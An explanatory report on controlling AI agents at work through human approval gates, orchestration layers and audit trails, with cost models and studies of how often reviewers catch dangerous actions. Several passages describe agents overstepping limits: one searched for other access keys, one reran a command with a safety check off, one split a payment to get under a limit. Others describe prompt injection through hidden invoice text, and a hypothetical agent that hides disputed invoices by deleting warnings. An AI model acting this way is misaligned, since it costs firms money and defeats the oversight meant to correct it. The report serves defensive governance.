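# Human approval, orchestration and audit trails in the governance of AI agents at work

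## AI agents at work and the three controls proposed for them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A language model on its own only produces text, but it becomes an agent when a developer lets that text operate other software, such as email, a customer database or a bank's payment service. Organisations use agents mostly to write and edit software, and some also let them answer customers, change records or pay bills.

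AI agents take actions, so their mistakes can cost money before anyone sees them. Proposals for governing agents at work repeatedly include three controls: human approval of certain actions before they take effect; orchestration, in which software outside the model limits what the agent may do and can stop it; and auditability, which means keeping a record that lets others reconstruct what happened. Advocates often add that firms that use these controls well will gain an advantage over competitors.

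### How an agent works

Consider an agent that checks and pays supplier invoices. Its developer writes instructions for it and supplies a list of tools, meaning other programs it may use. From then on the system runs in a loop:

1. The model reads all the text it has so far: the instructions, the list of tools and the invoice.
2. It writes a tool call, which is a single request to another program, for example to look up the purchase order that the invoice cites.
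3. Ordinary software receives the request and runs it.
4. The result comes back as text, joins what the model has already read, and the loop begins again.

The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the surrounding software halts it. An agent might need six passes to process a single invoice: opening the document, finding the supplier, fetching the purchase order, checking that the goods arrived, comparing the bank details and, in the only step that moves money, submitting the payment.

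In this loop, the model only proposes a payment and other software makes it, so a person or a program can step in before the payment goes through. The loop also creates a risk, because results return as text that the model reads alongside its instructions. The wording of a supplier's invoice can therefore change what the agent does next.

Firms were automating invoices with fixed workflows long before language models. In a fixed workflow, a programmer writes the steps in advance. For example, the workflow might pay an invoice if it matches the purchase order to within 2%, and otherwise send it to a clerk. It takes the same few paths every time and usually stops when it meets a case nobody foresaw. An agent improvises, so if a purchase order is missing, it might search old emails, write to the supplier or open a new supplier record. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also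 means nobody can list in advance everything the agent will do.

A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent and make the same errors, but a person reads its output before anything happens. If a clerk asks a chatbot whether an invoice looks right and then makes the payment herself, her reading is a check that costs the firm nothing extra to set up. An agent works without this check for periods that vary widely in length. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works without human intervention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the median stretch was about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous October.

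### Four causes of harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it takes too much initiative, it makes an honest mistake, it follows instructions planted in something it reads, or its model pursues a goal of its own. The list comes from work on programming agents, but it also applies fairly well to agents in an accounts department.

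An overeager agent understands its task and tries to complete it, but goes further than the user would allow. Anthropic describes one agent that hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access keys, and another that reran a command with a safety check switched off after the check had failed. If a payment system rejected a $14,000 invoice because the agent's limit was $10,000, the agent might submit two payments of $7,000 instead. Such overreach, which nobody asked for or authorised, is hard to spot because each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

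An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what its action will affect. It might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's work for its own. For example, an invoice agent might clean up apparent duplicates in a supplier file it believes is a practice copy, when the file is live and the entries are for two different companies with similar names.

Planted instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection, work because the model reads documents and orders in one stream of text. A fraudster could send an invoice with a line in white letters on a white background, telling the reader to replace the supplier's bank details before paying. A clerk would not see the line, but the model would read it like any other text. Of the causes listed, only this one involves an outside adversary, who can keep trying new wordings until one works.

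The remaining possibility is that a model pursues a goal of its own. If training left an invoice agent with a drive to clear as many invoices as possible, whatever its employer wants, it might mark disputed invoices as settled and delete the warnings that would reveal this. Anthropic wrote that it did not see such behaviour in practice, though it tests every model for it. That statement dates from the time of its Sonnet 4.6 model, which newer models have since overtaken, so it is weak evidence about the agents firms use now.

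These causes can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic cites three incidents from its internal log: an agent deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access key to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, though the misread instruction could equally count as an honest mistake. It also does not report how often each cause occurs, so a finance director cannot tell from the list which to worry about most.

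Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases, and a payment to the wrong account can be blocked without knowing why the agent proposed it. The cause matters afterwards, because the repairs differ. An agent that oversteps needs tighter permissions, one that confuses two suppliers needs better information, and one that a fraudster has hijacked needs its incoming documents screened.

### The three controls on an invoice agent

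For illustration, suppose the invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices a day, 5 of which are wrong or fraudulent, and the firm loses an average of $5,000, never recovered, on each bad invoice the agent pays. With no controls and an agent that pays everything, the firm loses $25,000 a day, or $25 per invoice handled. Checking every invoice therefore loses money if each check costs more than $25, even if the checks catch every bad invoice. An approver who clicks "yes" without looking will be right 99.5% of the time, and such long runs of harmless requests encourage approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate.

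Human approval is an authorised person's decision to allow or refuse an action before it takes effect. The point in the workflow where the action waits for this decision is called an approval gate. A human is "in the loop" when work cannot pass certain points without human input, and "on the loop" when the agent acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can intervene.

Orchestration means that software outside the model runs the agent's workflow. This software, called the orchestration layer, holds the agent's permissions, enforces rules on its tool calls, and can pause or stop the agent.

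Auditability is the degree to which an authorised outsider can reconstruct and check what a system did, and on whose authority. It depends on an audit trail, a time-ordered record of actions, inputs, permissions and approvals. Even a very long audit trail provides poor auditability if it leaves out who allowed what.

One of the 5 bad invoices is for $48,000, in the name of a supplier the firm has used for years but whose bank details changed two days ago. The agent finds a matching purchase order and proposes the payment. The orchestration layer has a rule that any payment above $10,000, or to an account that changed within the last 30 days, must wait, so it holds the tool call and sends it to a gate. A clerk there calls the supplier on the number in the old file, learns that nobody at the supplier changed any bank details, and refuses the payment. The audit trail records the invoice, the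 proposed payment, the rule that held it, the clerk's name and her reason. The next morning an investigator uses that record to find out how the bank details were changed and whether the agent has already paid other invoices to the same account.

Approval comes before the payment, orchestration applies on every pass of the agent's loop, and the audit trail is used afterwards. None of the three works well alone. If the agent can reach the bank's payment service by a route that the orchestration layer does not cover, it can make a payment that the clerk has refused. The layer also has to make sure that the payment sent has the same amount and account as the one she saw. Orchestration rules cover only the cases their author thought of, so a person has to handle any case that fits none of them. The audit trail depends on both other controls. Software outside the model has to write it, because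 an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out, by error or otherwise. If no person or rule authorised a payment, even a perfect record can only show that the money left. Approval and orchestration also depend on the record, because without it the firm cannot find out whether its rules are ever triggered or whether its approvers ever refuse.

### How far organisations use agents

Official statistics mostly count firms that use AI of any kind, a far larger group than firms that let agents act. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "AI use" to mean only that a firm applies AI in at least one function. Estimates of this broad measure vary widely. In the United States, it was between 17% and 20% of businesses from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at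 least 10 employees, it was 35% in Britain in June 2026, according to the national statistical office, ONS, and 37% in Germany, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, put it at 69%. Part of the spread comes from the wording of the question. ONS says that asking whether a firm uses any AI anywhere in its operations produces higher figures than asking about direct use by workers or particular functions.

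Use also tends to be shallow. Only 10% of the British firms that use AI told ONS that they use it extensively. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 66% of US firms with AI use it only to assist with tasks that people still do.

Official evidence on AI agents is thin. The best figure comes from France's central bank, which surveyed some 7,000 firms with 20 or more employees between February and April 2026. *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports that 67% used generative AI, and that 25% of those used tools in a category that includes coding tools and AI agents. Together, these figures imply about 17% of firms, though some of them will have coding tools but no agents. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) gives a lower figure. It reports that 19.2% of businesses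 use AI and that 13.7% of those use AI-based decision-making systems, which works out to about 2.6% of all businesses. Such systems need not be agents, so the level is a rough proxy at best. The upward trend is clearer, since the same calculation for a year earlier gives 0.7%.

Surveys of large companies give much higher figures. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in the McKinsey survey *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. In finance, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) says that 52% of firms are experimenting with agents, a much earlier stage than relying on them. The highest figure comes from the outsourcing firm Genpact, which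 has services to sell. According to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026), 79% of respondents to the firm's survey had agents in production, but only 20% said that their organisations used them broadly and consistently.

These figures suggest that agents do real work in a small minority of ordinary firms and in perhaps two in five very large ones, though the second estimate relies on what respondents told a consultancy. Much of that work is still programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls by agents through Anthropic's public interface, according to company data described by The Decoder, while finance, sales and customer service each accounted for a few percent at most. Much of the evidence on how the three controls perform also comes from programmers.

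Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026) found that 55% of Finnish enterprises used AI in spring 2026, while 27% of all enterprises had documented any guidelines or practices for it. At least half of the enterprises using AI therefore had no documented guidelines or practices for its use.

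## Human approval and which actions should need it

An approval gate holds an action until someone responds, but that person may respond without making a real decision. Approval is a real decision when the approver has authority over the action, decides before it takes effect, sees the actual action, has the time and knowledge to judge it, and can refuse without penalty.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophy and psychology to reach similar conditions. It argues that a supervisor can reduce risk only if she has causal power (her choice changes what happens), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can pay attention and follow through) and fitting intentions (she wants to prevent the harm). The paper uses the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that only seems to change the outcome, such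 as a broken stop button. Approval gates can have the same fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an approval queue whose missing parts let scripts bypass the path that should have waited for a person.

The penalty for refusing is often indirect. A clerk who holds up a genuine invoice hears from an angry supplier, whereas a bad invoice she approves may never be traced to her. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that if objecting carries a penalty, "no one's going to push the red button". Sterz and colleagues warn that supervisors who must file a report after every override may also let things through when they doubt they can explain the refusal. A firm that wants reasons on record can avoid this by asking the clerk for a one-line reason whether she approves or refuses.

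### Three hard cases

A firm that relies on human approval has to ask whether each kind of request gets real attention. A manager who approves 300 requests in two hours spends an average of 24 seconds on each. That is enough time to confirm that a $40 stationery bill matches its purchase order, but not to call a supplier about new bank details, so the manager may really approve the bill but rubber-stamp the change of account. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, applies similar reasoning to recruitment. It describes a hiring manager who was trained to review every candidate's score, but who looked at the candidates the software had marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as automated decisions, even though a person clicked on them.

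Suppose a supervisor approves an agent's plan to clear the unpaid invoices from March. The agent finds that one supplier is missing from the database and opens a new record, which the plan did not mention. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" in which agents revise their plans as they meet errors and missing information. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compute the average speed of each fruit fly and then average across the group. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck the answer fell within the accepted range, so anyone who approved the plan and then checked only the answer would have missed the change. Approval of a plan covers the steps it spells out, such as which suppliers to pay and up to what amount. Nobody has approved the new supplier record, so software should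 send that step to a person for approval.

A payment that the firm can recall for an hour is harder to classify, because the answer depends on who controls the recall. If the firm's own software holds the payment for an hour before passing it to the bank, a clerk who cancels it in that time has decided before any money moves. If the bank has already paid and the firm can only ask for the money back, a fraudster may empty the account within minutes. Even a reliable hold is weaker than a gate, which blocks a payment until someone approves it. When a hold ends, the payment goes out even if nobody has looked at it, so a hold amounts to approval only for payments that somebody examined.

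### Approval compared with other kinds of oversight

Firms also use several other arrangements, which differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | When the person acts | If the person does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of an action | Before it takes effect | The action waits | Attention falls as requests accumulate |
| Approval of a plan | Before the work starts | The work waits | Later steps can depart from the plan |
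| Escalation by the agent | When the agent asks | The action waits, if the agent asked | A confident mistake prompts no question |
| Sampling after the fact | After the effect | The action stands | It comes too late for the sampled action |
| Watching with power to intervene | While the agent works | The action goes ahead | The person has to notice in time |

Escalation looks efficient because people see only the doubtful cases, but it depends on the agent recognising them. An agent that mistakes the live supplier file for a practice copy has no doubt to report, and a fraudster who plants instructions can include one not to ask. It is safer to have software outside the model trigger the request for human review. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sensitive data and irreversible operations among the possible triggers, and a program can detect both without relying on the agent's confidence.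 In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the orchestrator can also request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or accumulating cost, which no single action would reveal.

A clerk who checks 50 of yesterday's 1,000 payments is too late to stop them, but she learns roughly how often the agent is wrong. A firm needs that estimate to decide which actions should need approval. Checking an agent's steps as well as its results takes longer. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They consider live monitoring harder than auditing afterwards because someone watching live has to follow the same kind of material while the agent is still acting.

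### When a review is worth its cost

Approval gives the strongest protection of these arrangements, but it takes a person's time on every action, including all the harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the action is harmful.
- L is the loss if it goes ahead, counting only what the firm cannot recover.
- d is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action.
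- c is the cost of one review, including delay and harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

Without a review, the firm expects to lose p × L on each action. With one, it loses money only when the reviewer misses the harm, so the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − d), but the firm also pays c every time. The review saves more than it costs when

p × L × d > c.

In the earlier example of the invoice agent, 5 in every 1,000 invoices are bad, so p = 0.005. We assume that a clerk stops 60% of the bad ones and that c = $2. This could be $1 for 90 seconds of the clerk's time at $40 an hour, $0.50 for delay, and $0.50 for wrongly refused invoices, if the clerk refuses one harmless invoice in 100 and each costs $50 to fix.

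If a bad payment costs $5,000, the expected benefit of a review is 0.005 × 5,000 × 0.6 = $15, well above its $2 cost. If a bad payment costs $200, the expected benefit is $0.60, so the firm loses an average of $1.40 on each review. Review breaks even when a bad payment costs about $667. With bad payments at $5,000 each, reviewing all of the firm's 1,000 daily invoices would cost $2,000 and cut the expected daily loss from $25,000 to $10,000.

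The rule slightly extends one from manufacturing. In 1986, the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming proposed that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, as Michel Baudin's blog (2017) explains. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* calls this the all-or-none rule, because under certain assumptions the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. Deming's ratio doesn't account for defects that inspectors miss. This omission matters little when a gauge measures steel parts, but it matters more for invoices, because a clerk who checks hundreds of them will miss some errors.

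How many of an agent's cases should go to a person depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. *READY or Not* (2026) compares 496 policies for making that choice. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raises the average share of cases sent for review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 of the policies send every case to a person. Both rates are assumptions, and a firm that guesses its own rate could make an equally large error.

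The reviewer's success rate also depends on how many actions need approval. Suppose the firm adds thousands of small invoices to the queue, and the extra work lowers d from 0.6 to 0.5 for everything in it. Each $5,000 invoice then loses $2.50 of protection, which is more than it costs to review. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) therefore treats reviewers' time as limited and assigns it where it improves results most. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer. If requests exceed it, the firm should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

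Repeated errors, however, are a reason for more review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that follows an instruction in a vendor's web page and places forty bad orders before anyone checks. If each order costs $200, a review that can stop only one order is not worth $2. But if stopping the first order also stops the other thirty-nine, reviewing it could prevent a loss of $8,000 and has an expected benefit of $24.

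The book expresses this in a formula. Let a be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, h the expected harm from one such action, and β the strength with which errors spread. The average cost per action is then

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa).

If β is zero, Deming's all-or-none result applies, and people should review every action when h exceeds c and none otherwise. If errors spread and h is below c, total cost is lowest when the unreviewed share of actions is (c − h) / (2βh), capped at 100%. With β = 1.5, people should check roughly a fifth of the actions when h is about 0.3 times the cost of a review, and over 90% when it is 0.8 times the cost. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error, so it overstates what review achieves. According to the book, nobody has estimated the formula's parameters in a real deployment.

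### What the cost rule leaves out

A firm seldom knows p before it starts, but the rule needs only p × d, which the firm can estimate from its own reviews. If reviewers correctly stop 3 harmful payments in 1,000, p × d is about 0.003. If they find none, the firm can still estimate an upper limit. By a standard statistical approximation, an event that has not occurred in n independent trials has a rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 reviews in which the clerk found nothing wrong, p × d is probably below 1%, so reviewing actions with a possible loss of $200 is not worth $2. To stop reviewing actions with a possible loss of $5,000, the firm would need about 7,500 reviews that found nothing wrong.

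A clean record can also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that if users always approve a type of action, developers might consider approving it automatically. This is risky on its own, because inattentive reviewers also approve everything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. This measures d separately, so the firm can tell a safe agent from an inattentive reviewer. Neither method gives a stable p against an adversary, because a fraudster who learns that the firm checks payments above $10,000 will send invoices for $9,900.

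The calculation is also unreliable for rare catastrophes. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying records worth $50 million, a reviewer with d = 0.6 provides a benefit of $30. If the chance is one in 100 million, the benefit is $0.30. No firm has enough data to tell these probabilities apart, yet the decision to review depends on which is right. Expected value also treats a loss a thousand times as large as a thousand times as bad, but a loss that bankrupts the firm is worse than that, because there are no later years over which to average it. For actions that could cause such losses, it makes more sense to require approval whatever the estimate, or to remove the agent's ability to take them.

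The rule also counts only the firm's own money. If an agent wrongly closes a customer's account or rejects a job applicant, most of the harm falls on someone else, so the firm may save money by skipping the review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* addresses this outside the cost formula by requiring that some decisions, including those with legal effects on a person, always go to a human. Adding a price for such harm to L wouldn't be enough, because a person has a claim to a fair hearing even when the hearing costs more than the decision is worth.

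### Sorting actions in practice

Firms sort actions by features that are easier to observe than p and L, which nobody will estimate for every tool call. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by reversibility and by how much damage a wrong one would do. Under its scheme, software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person.

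Reversibility matters because it determines how much of a loss the firm can recover, but it is easy to misjudge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* requires approval for deletions and payments but classes sending an email as recoverable, so the agent may send one while notifying the user. If an email quotes a customer the wrong price and the customer acts on it, the firm can no longer undo the mistake as it could have when the email was a draft.

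Money is the simplest feature to measure, which leads to thresholds like the $10,000 limit in the invoice example. Under the cost rule, with d = 0.6 and c = $2, skipping the review of a payment just under $10,000 makes sense only if fewer than 1 in 3,000 such payments are bad. That could be true of regular payments to old accounts, but it would be reckless to assume it of accounts that changed last week. The amount is also a poor guide to the loss. A firm can probably reclaim a $50,000 overpayment to the tax office, whereas $900 sent to a fraudster is gone. Since an agent or a supplier can split a large payment into small ones, the limit should apply to the total over a day or a task as well as to each payment.

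Legal exposure covers actions that could break a law or contract or affect someone's rights. A firm cannot weigh these risks against a clerk's time as it would an ordinary loss, so a person reviews such actions even when the sum is tiny. Novelty matters because the firm has little evidence about p for a new action, such as a first payment to a supplier, and an error there may be the first of many. The firm can reasonably review early cases closely and relax as evidence accumulates.

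*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* works out a policy that combines several of these features. It applies a set of rules to 84 combinations of action, value and source of instruction. The agent may carry out 7 of them alone, 42 go to a person and the software refuses 35. Reading and drafting on a trusted instruction need no approval. Every payment does, however small, because the policy treats payments as irreversible. If the instruction came from a document that the agent retrieved, the software refuses the payment. That refusal would stop the fraudulent invoice with white text. But because every other payment needs approval, a firm with many $200 payments would lose money on most of its reviews, at least on the assumptions used here.

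### Separation of duties

Long before AI agents, accountants divided payment work between people, because an employee who controls a payment from start to finish can steal or make mistakes without anyone noticing. Plante Moran's *What's at stake when organizations lack proper segregation of duties* (2019) recommends that different people record, authorise and process payments. An invoice agent that can open a supplier record, accept the invoice and send the money combines all three duties. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies the principle to software by separating whatever proposes an action from whatever decides on it and whatever executes it.

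Agents also create a duty that traditional payment departments did not have, which is setting the agent's instructions and limits. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), from COSO, which publishes a widely used internal control framework, recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve or review its output. Otherwise, one person could raise the agent's limit from $10,000 to $50,000 and then approve a payment of $48,000. In COSO's example, an agent posts accounting entries automatically if its confidence is high enough, and any change to that threshold requires approval from more than one party, followed by sample checks.

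Dividing work between an agent and an approver achieves little if both rely on the same information. A manager might approve the AI's match between an entry and its documents using only the AI's output, or might repeat the match for some or all of the items. COSO expects stronger evidence that the AI works in the first case. A second agent might not be independent either. If two copies of one model read the same fraudulent invoice, a line hidden in it may mislead both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that at least one agent in a chain check against an independent source.

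Firms often require two people to approve large payments. The book describes a 2024 case in which an employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of a chief financial officer and several colleagues. It recommends confirming such requests on a known phone number and requiring several people to authorise transfers above a threshold. The cost rule can be used to decide when to add a second approver. If the first approver stops 60% of bad payments and the second stops 60% of the rest, the second adds 24 percentage points of detection. For a $5,000 loss at p = 0.005, this is worth $6. At the same p, a $2 second review is worth its cost for losses above about $1,667. The gain is much smaller if the second approver sees the first signature and trusts it.

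### How firms say they place their gates

*45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (Gillespie, 2026) reports on a survey of 518 US executives that the automation company Zapier commissioned in July 2026. All respondents came from companies with at least 100 employees and a formal AI policy. Zapier has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a feature that pauses automated work for human approval.

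The companies differ widely in which AI actions they require people to approve. Of these companies, 26% require approval for every action that people can feasibly review, 29% for most actions, 30% only for high-stakes actions, and 15% for none. When deciding what needs approval, 66% consider regulation, 52% consider whether they can undo the action, and 49% consider its dollar value or business impact. The policy varies by department at 62% of the companies.

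Thirty-eight percent of the executives said their company had suffered negative consequences after using AI tools without human review. Within this group, 54% had spent significant time correcting or redoing work, 39% had delayed or lost revenue, 38% reported damage to their reputation and 36% had legal or compliance problems. Also, 38% had disciplined an employee or team or held them accountable.

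Of the executives whose companies had experienced problems, 49% said their workplace had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% of the others. The groups had roughly 200 and 320 people, so chance cannot explain the gap. Gillespie suggests that heavy oversight may cause failures because hurried reviewers rubber-stamp the work, or that companies that watch closely may notice more failures. The first explanation fits poorly with the survey question, which was about harm from AI use *without* human review. Companies may instead have added approval gates after something went wrong, leaving their executives to put up with the delays. Companies that use AI heavily could also have both more incidents and more gates. Executives were surveyed only once, and it is unclear from the article whether the gates or the problems came first, so the survey can't establish which explanation is right.

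The headline figure of 45% is the sum of the 30% and 15%, and the data support it. Other conclusions go further than the data. Gillespie writes that companies approving every feasible action get no better output than those that review only high-stakes work, but the article doesn't measure either group's output. She also writes that most executives want a human involved when AI touches the budget, although 60% would let it approve a budget item under $1,000 without telling them first. Her advice to place approval gates based on reversibility agrees with the cost rule, but the survey shows only that about half of companies do this, not that it works. Her case for a few well-placed gates also suits Zapier's product.

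Heavy gating may also lead staff to bypass approval, which leaves reviewers unable to stop those actions. In a separate Zapier survey of 548 executives at companies with 500 or more employees, nearly four in five said that their employees bypass or work around governance processes to deploy or change AI workflows faster. The question covered governance in general, so it does not measure how many people avoid approval gates.

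## How often human approvers stop a harmful action

The value of a review depends on the reviewer's chance of stopping a harmful action (d in the cost rule). The invoice example assumed that d was 60%. Experiments published in 2026 found rates from about 5% to about 60%, so a firm that takes its figure from the wrong experiment could overestimate its protection more than tenfold.

### One dangerous command per session

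The largest experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), produced the lowest rates. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, where the agent asked their permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

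Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks each tool call in place of a person, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

The testers would have added little as a second check. The automated reviewer alone stopped 89.0% of the commands, and counting the testers' refusals as well raises this to 89.6%, or 943 commands. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the automated reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that it let through. They refused 6, so they did worse on the commands that it missed than on those it stopped.

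Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have approved prompts quickly from the start, and the article does not say whether the vendor chose at random when each tester would see the dangerous command.

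With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger problem, because the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer may look harder at a command that would delete her own work, but people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer, and it published the experiment while announcing that the reviewer would become the default. The article gives no false alarm rate for either the people or the program, and without one, a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people miss dangerous commands than that the program is the better reviewer overall. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts make people careless but points out that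 the program would still have let 11% of the commands through.

If the firm's clerk were as inattentive as these testers, most of its reviews would lose money. With 5 bad invoices in 1,000, a $2 review breaks even when a bad payment costs $667, if the clerk catches 60% of bad invoices. The break-even loss rises to about $2,900 if the clerk catches 13.6%, and to $8,000 if the clerk catches 5%.

### Prompts in everyday programming

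Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they evidently read some requests. But the 39% does not show how often people notice a dangerous step, because a developer may reject a plan when she prefers another design.

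Many commands never reach a person. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, a prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both.

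Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. According to The Decoder's account of an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

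The reasons for interrupting are little evidence that these users stop more harm. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, warns that a long record of approvals does not necessarily show trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

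### Overreach in a simulated day

A study of people with less technical knowledge found a much higher rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each request described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

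One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the 10 actions that a model had escalated, including all 7 cases of overreach. Members of the third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Average prompts per person | Share of overreach stopped |
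|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model allows or escalates | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The group that reviewed every action approved 94% of the necessary ones, so its members could largely tell necessary actions from overreach. They averaged about 8 seconds per decision. The second group had far fewer prompts but stopped no more overreach, which suggests that 18 requests are too few for fatigue to matter much.

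Standing rules did worst because participants set most of them, 114 of 140 (81%), to "ask". Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 prompted the participants to decide. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked only overreach.

The "ask" rules explain why the policy gave no extra protection, but not why it did worse than requiring approval for every action. These participants approved 67% of the prompts for overreach, compared with 40% in the first group. If they had refused as often as the first group, they would have stopped about 150 of the 245 actions, or 61%. Selection could explain part of the difference in approval rates, because people strict enough to write "never" did not see those prompts. But it cannot explain the lower total of stopped actions,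 which includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Writing rules may make people feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

Yan recruited more people for only the standing-rules group after random assignment ended. These extra recruits do not account for the result, because the gap with the first group was larger in the original sample, at 25 percentage points.

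Overreach is also a broader category than harm. In the first group, 30 of 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group stopped 68% of overreach. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may also want it. Other approvals look more like lapses. Participants in the standing-rules group approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions that they themselves had earlier said the agent should never take.

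### Why the two rates differ so much

Fatigue explains only a small part of the gap between 14% and 60%. Anthropic's testers refused just 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. These early misses look more like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. Unlike fatigue, which builds up over a session, automation bias can affect the first request, so shorter queues and more breaks would not fix it.

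The rarity of harmful actions probably matters more. Overreach made up 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day, whereas each of Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of cases with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, this happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, while their ability to tell targets from other things changes much less. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same pattern as novices. But these experiments involved searching images, and the rise of 23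 percentage points is only half of the gap between the two agent studies.

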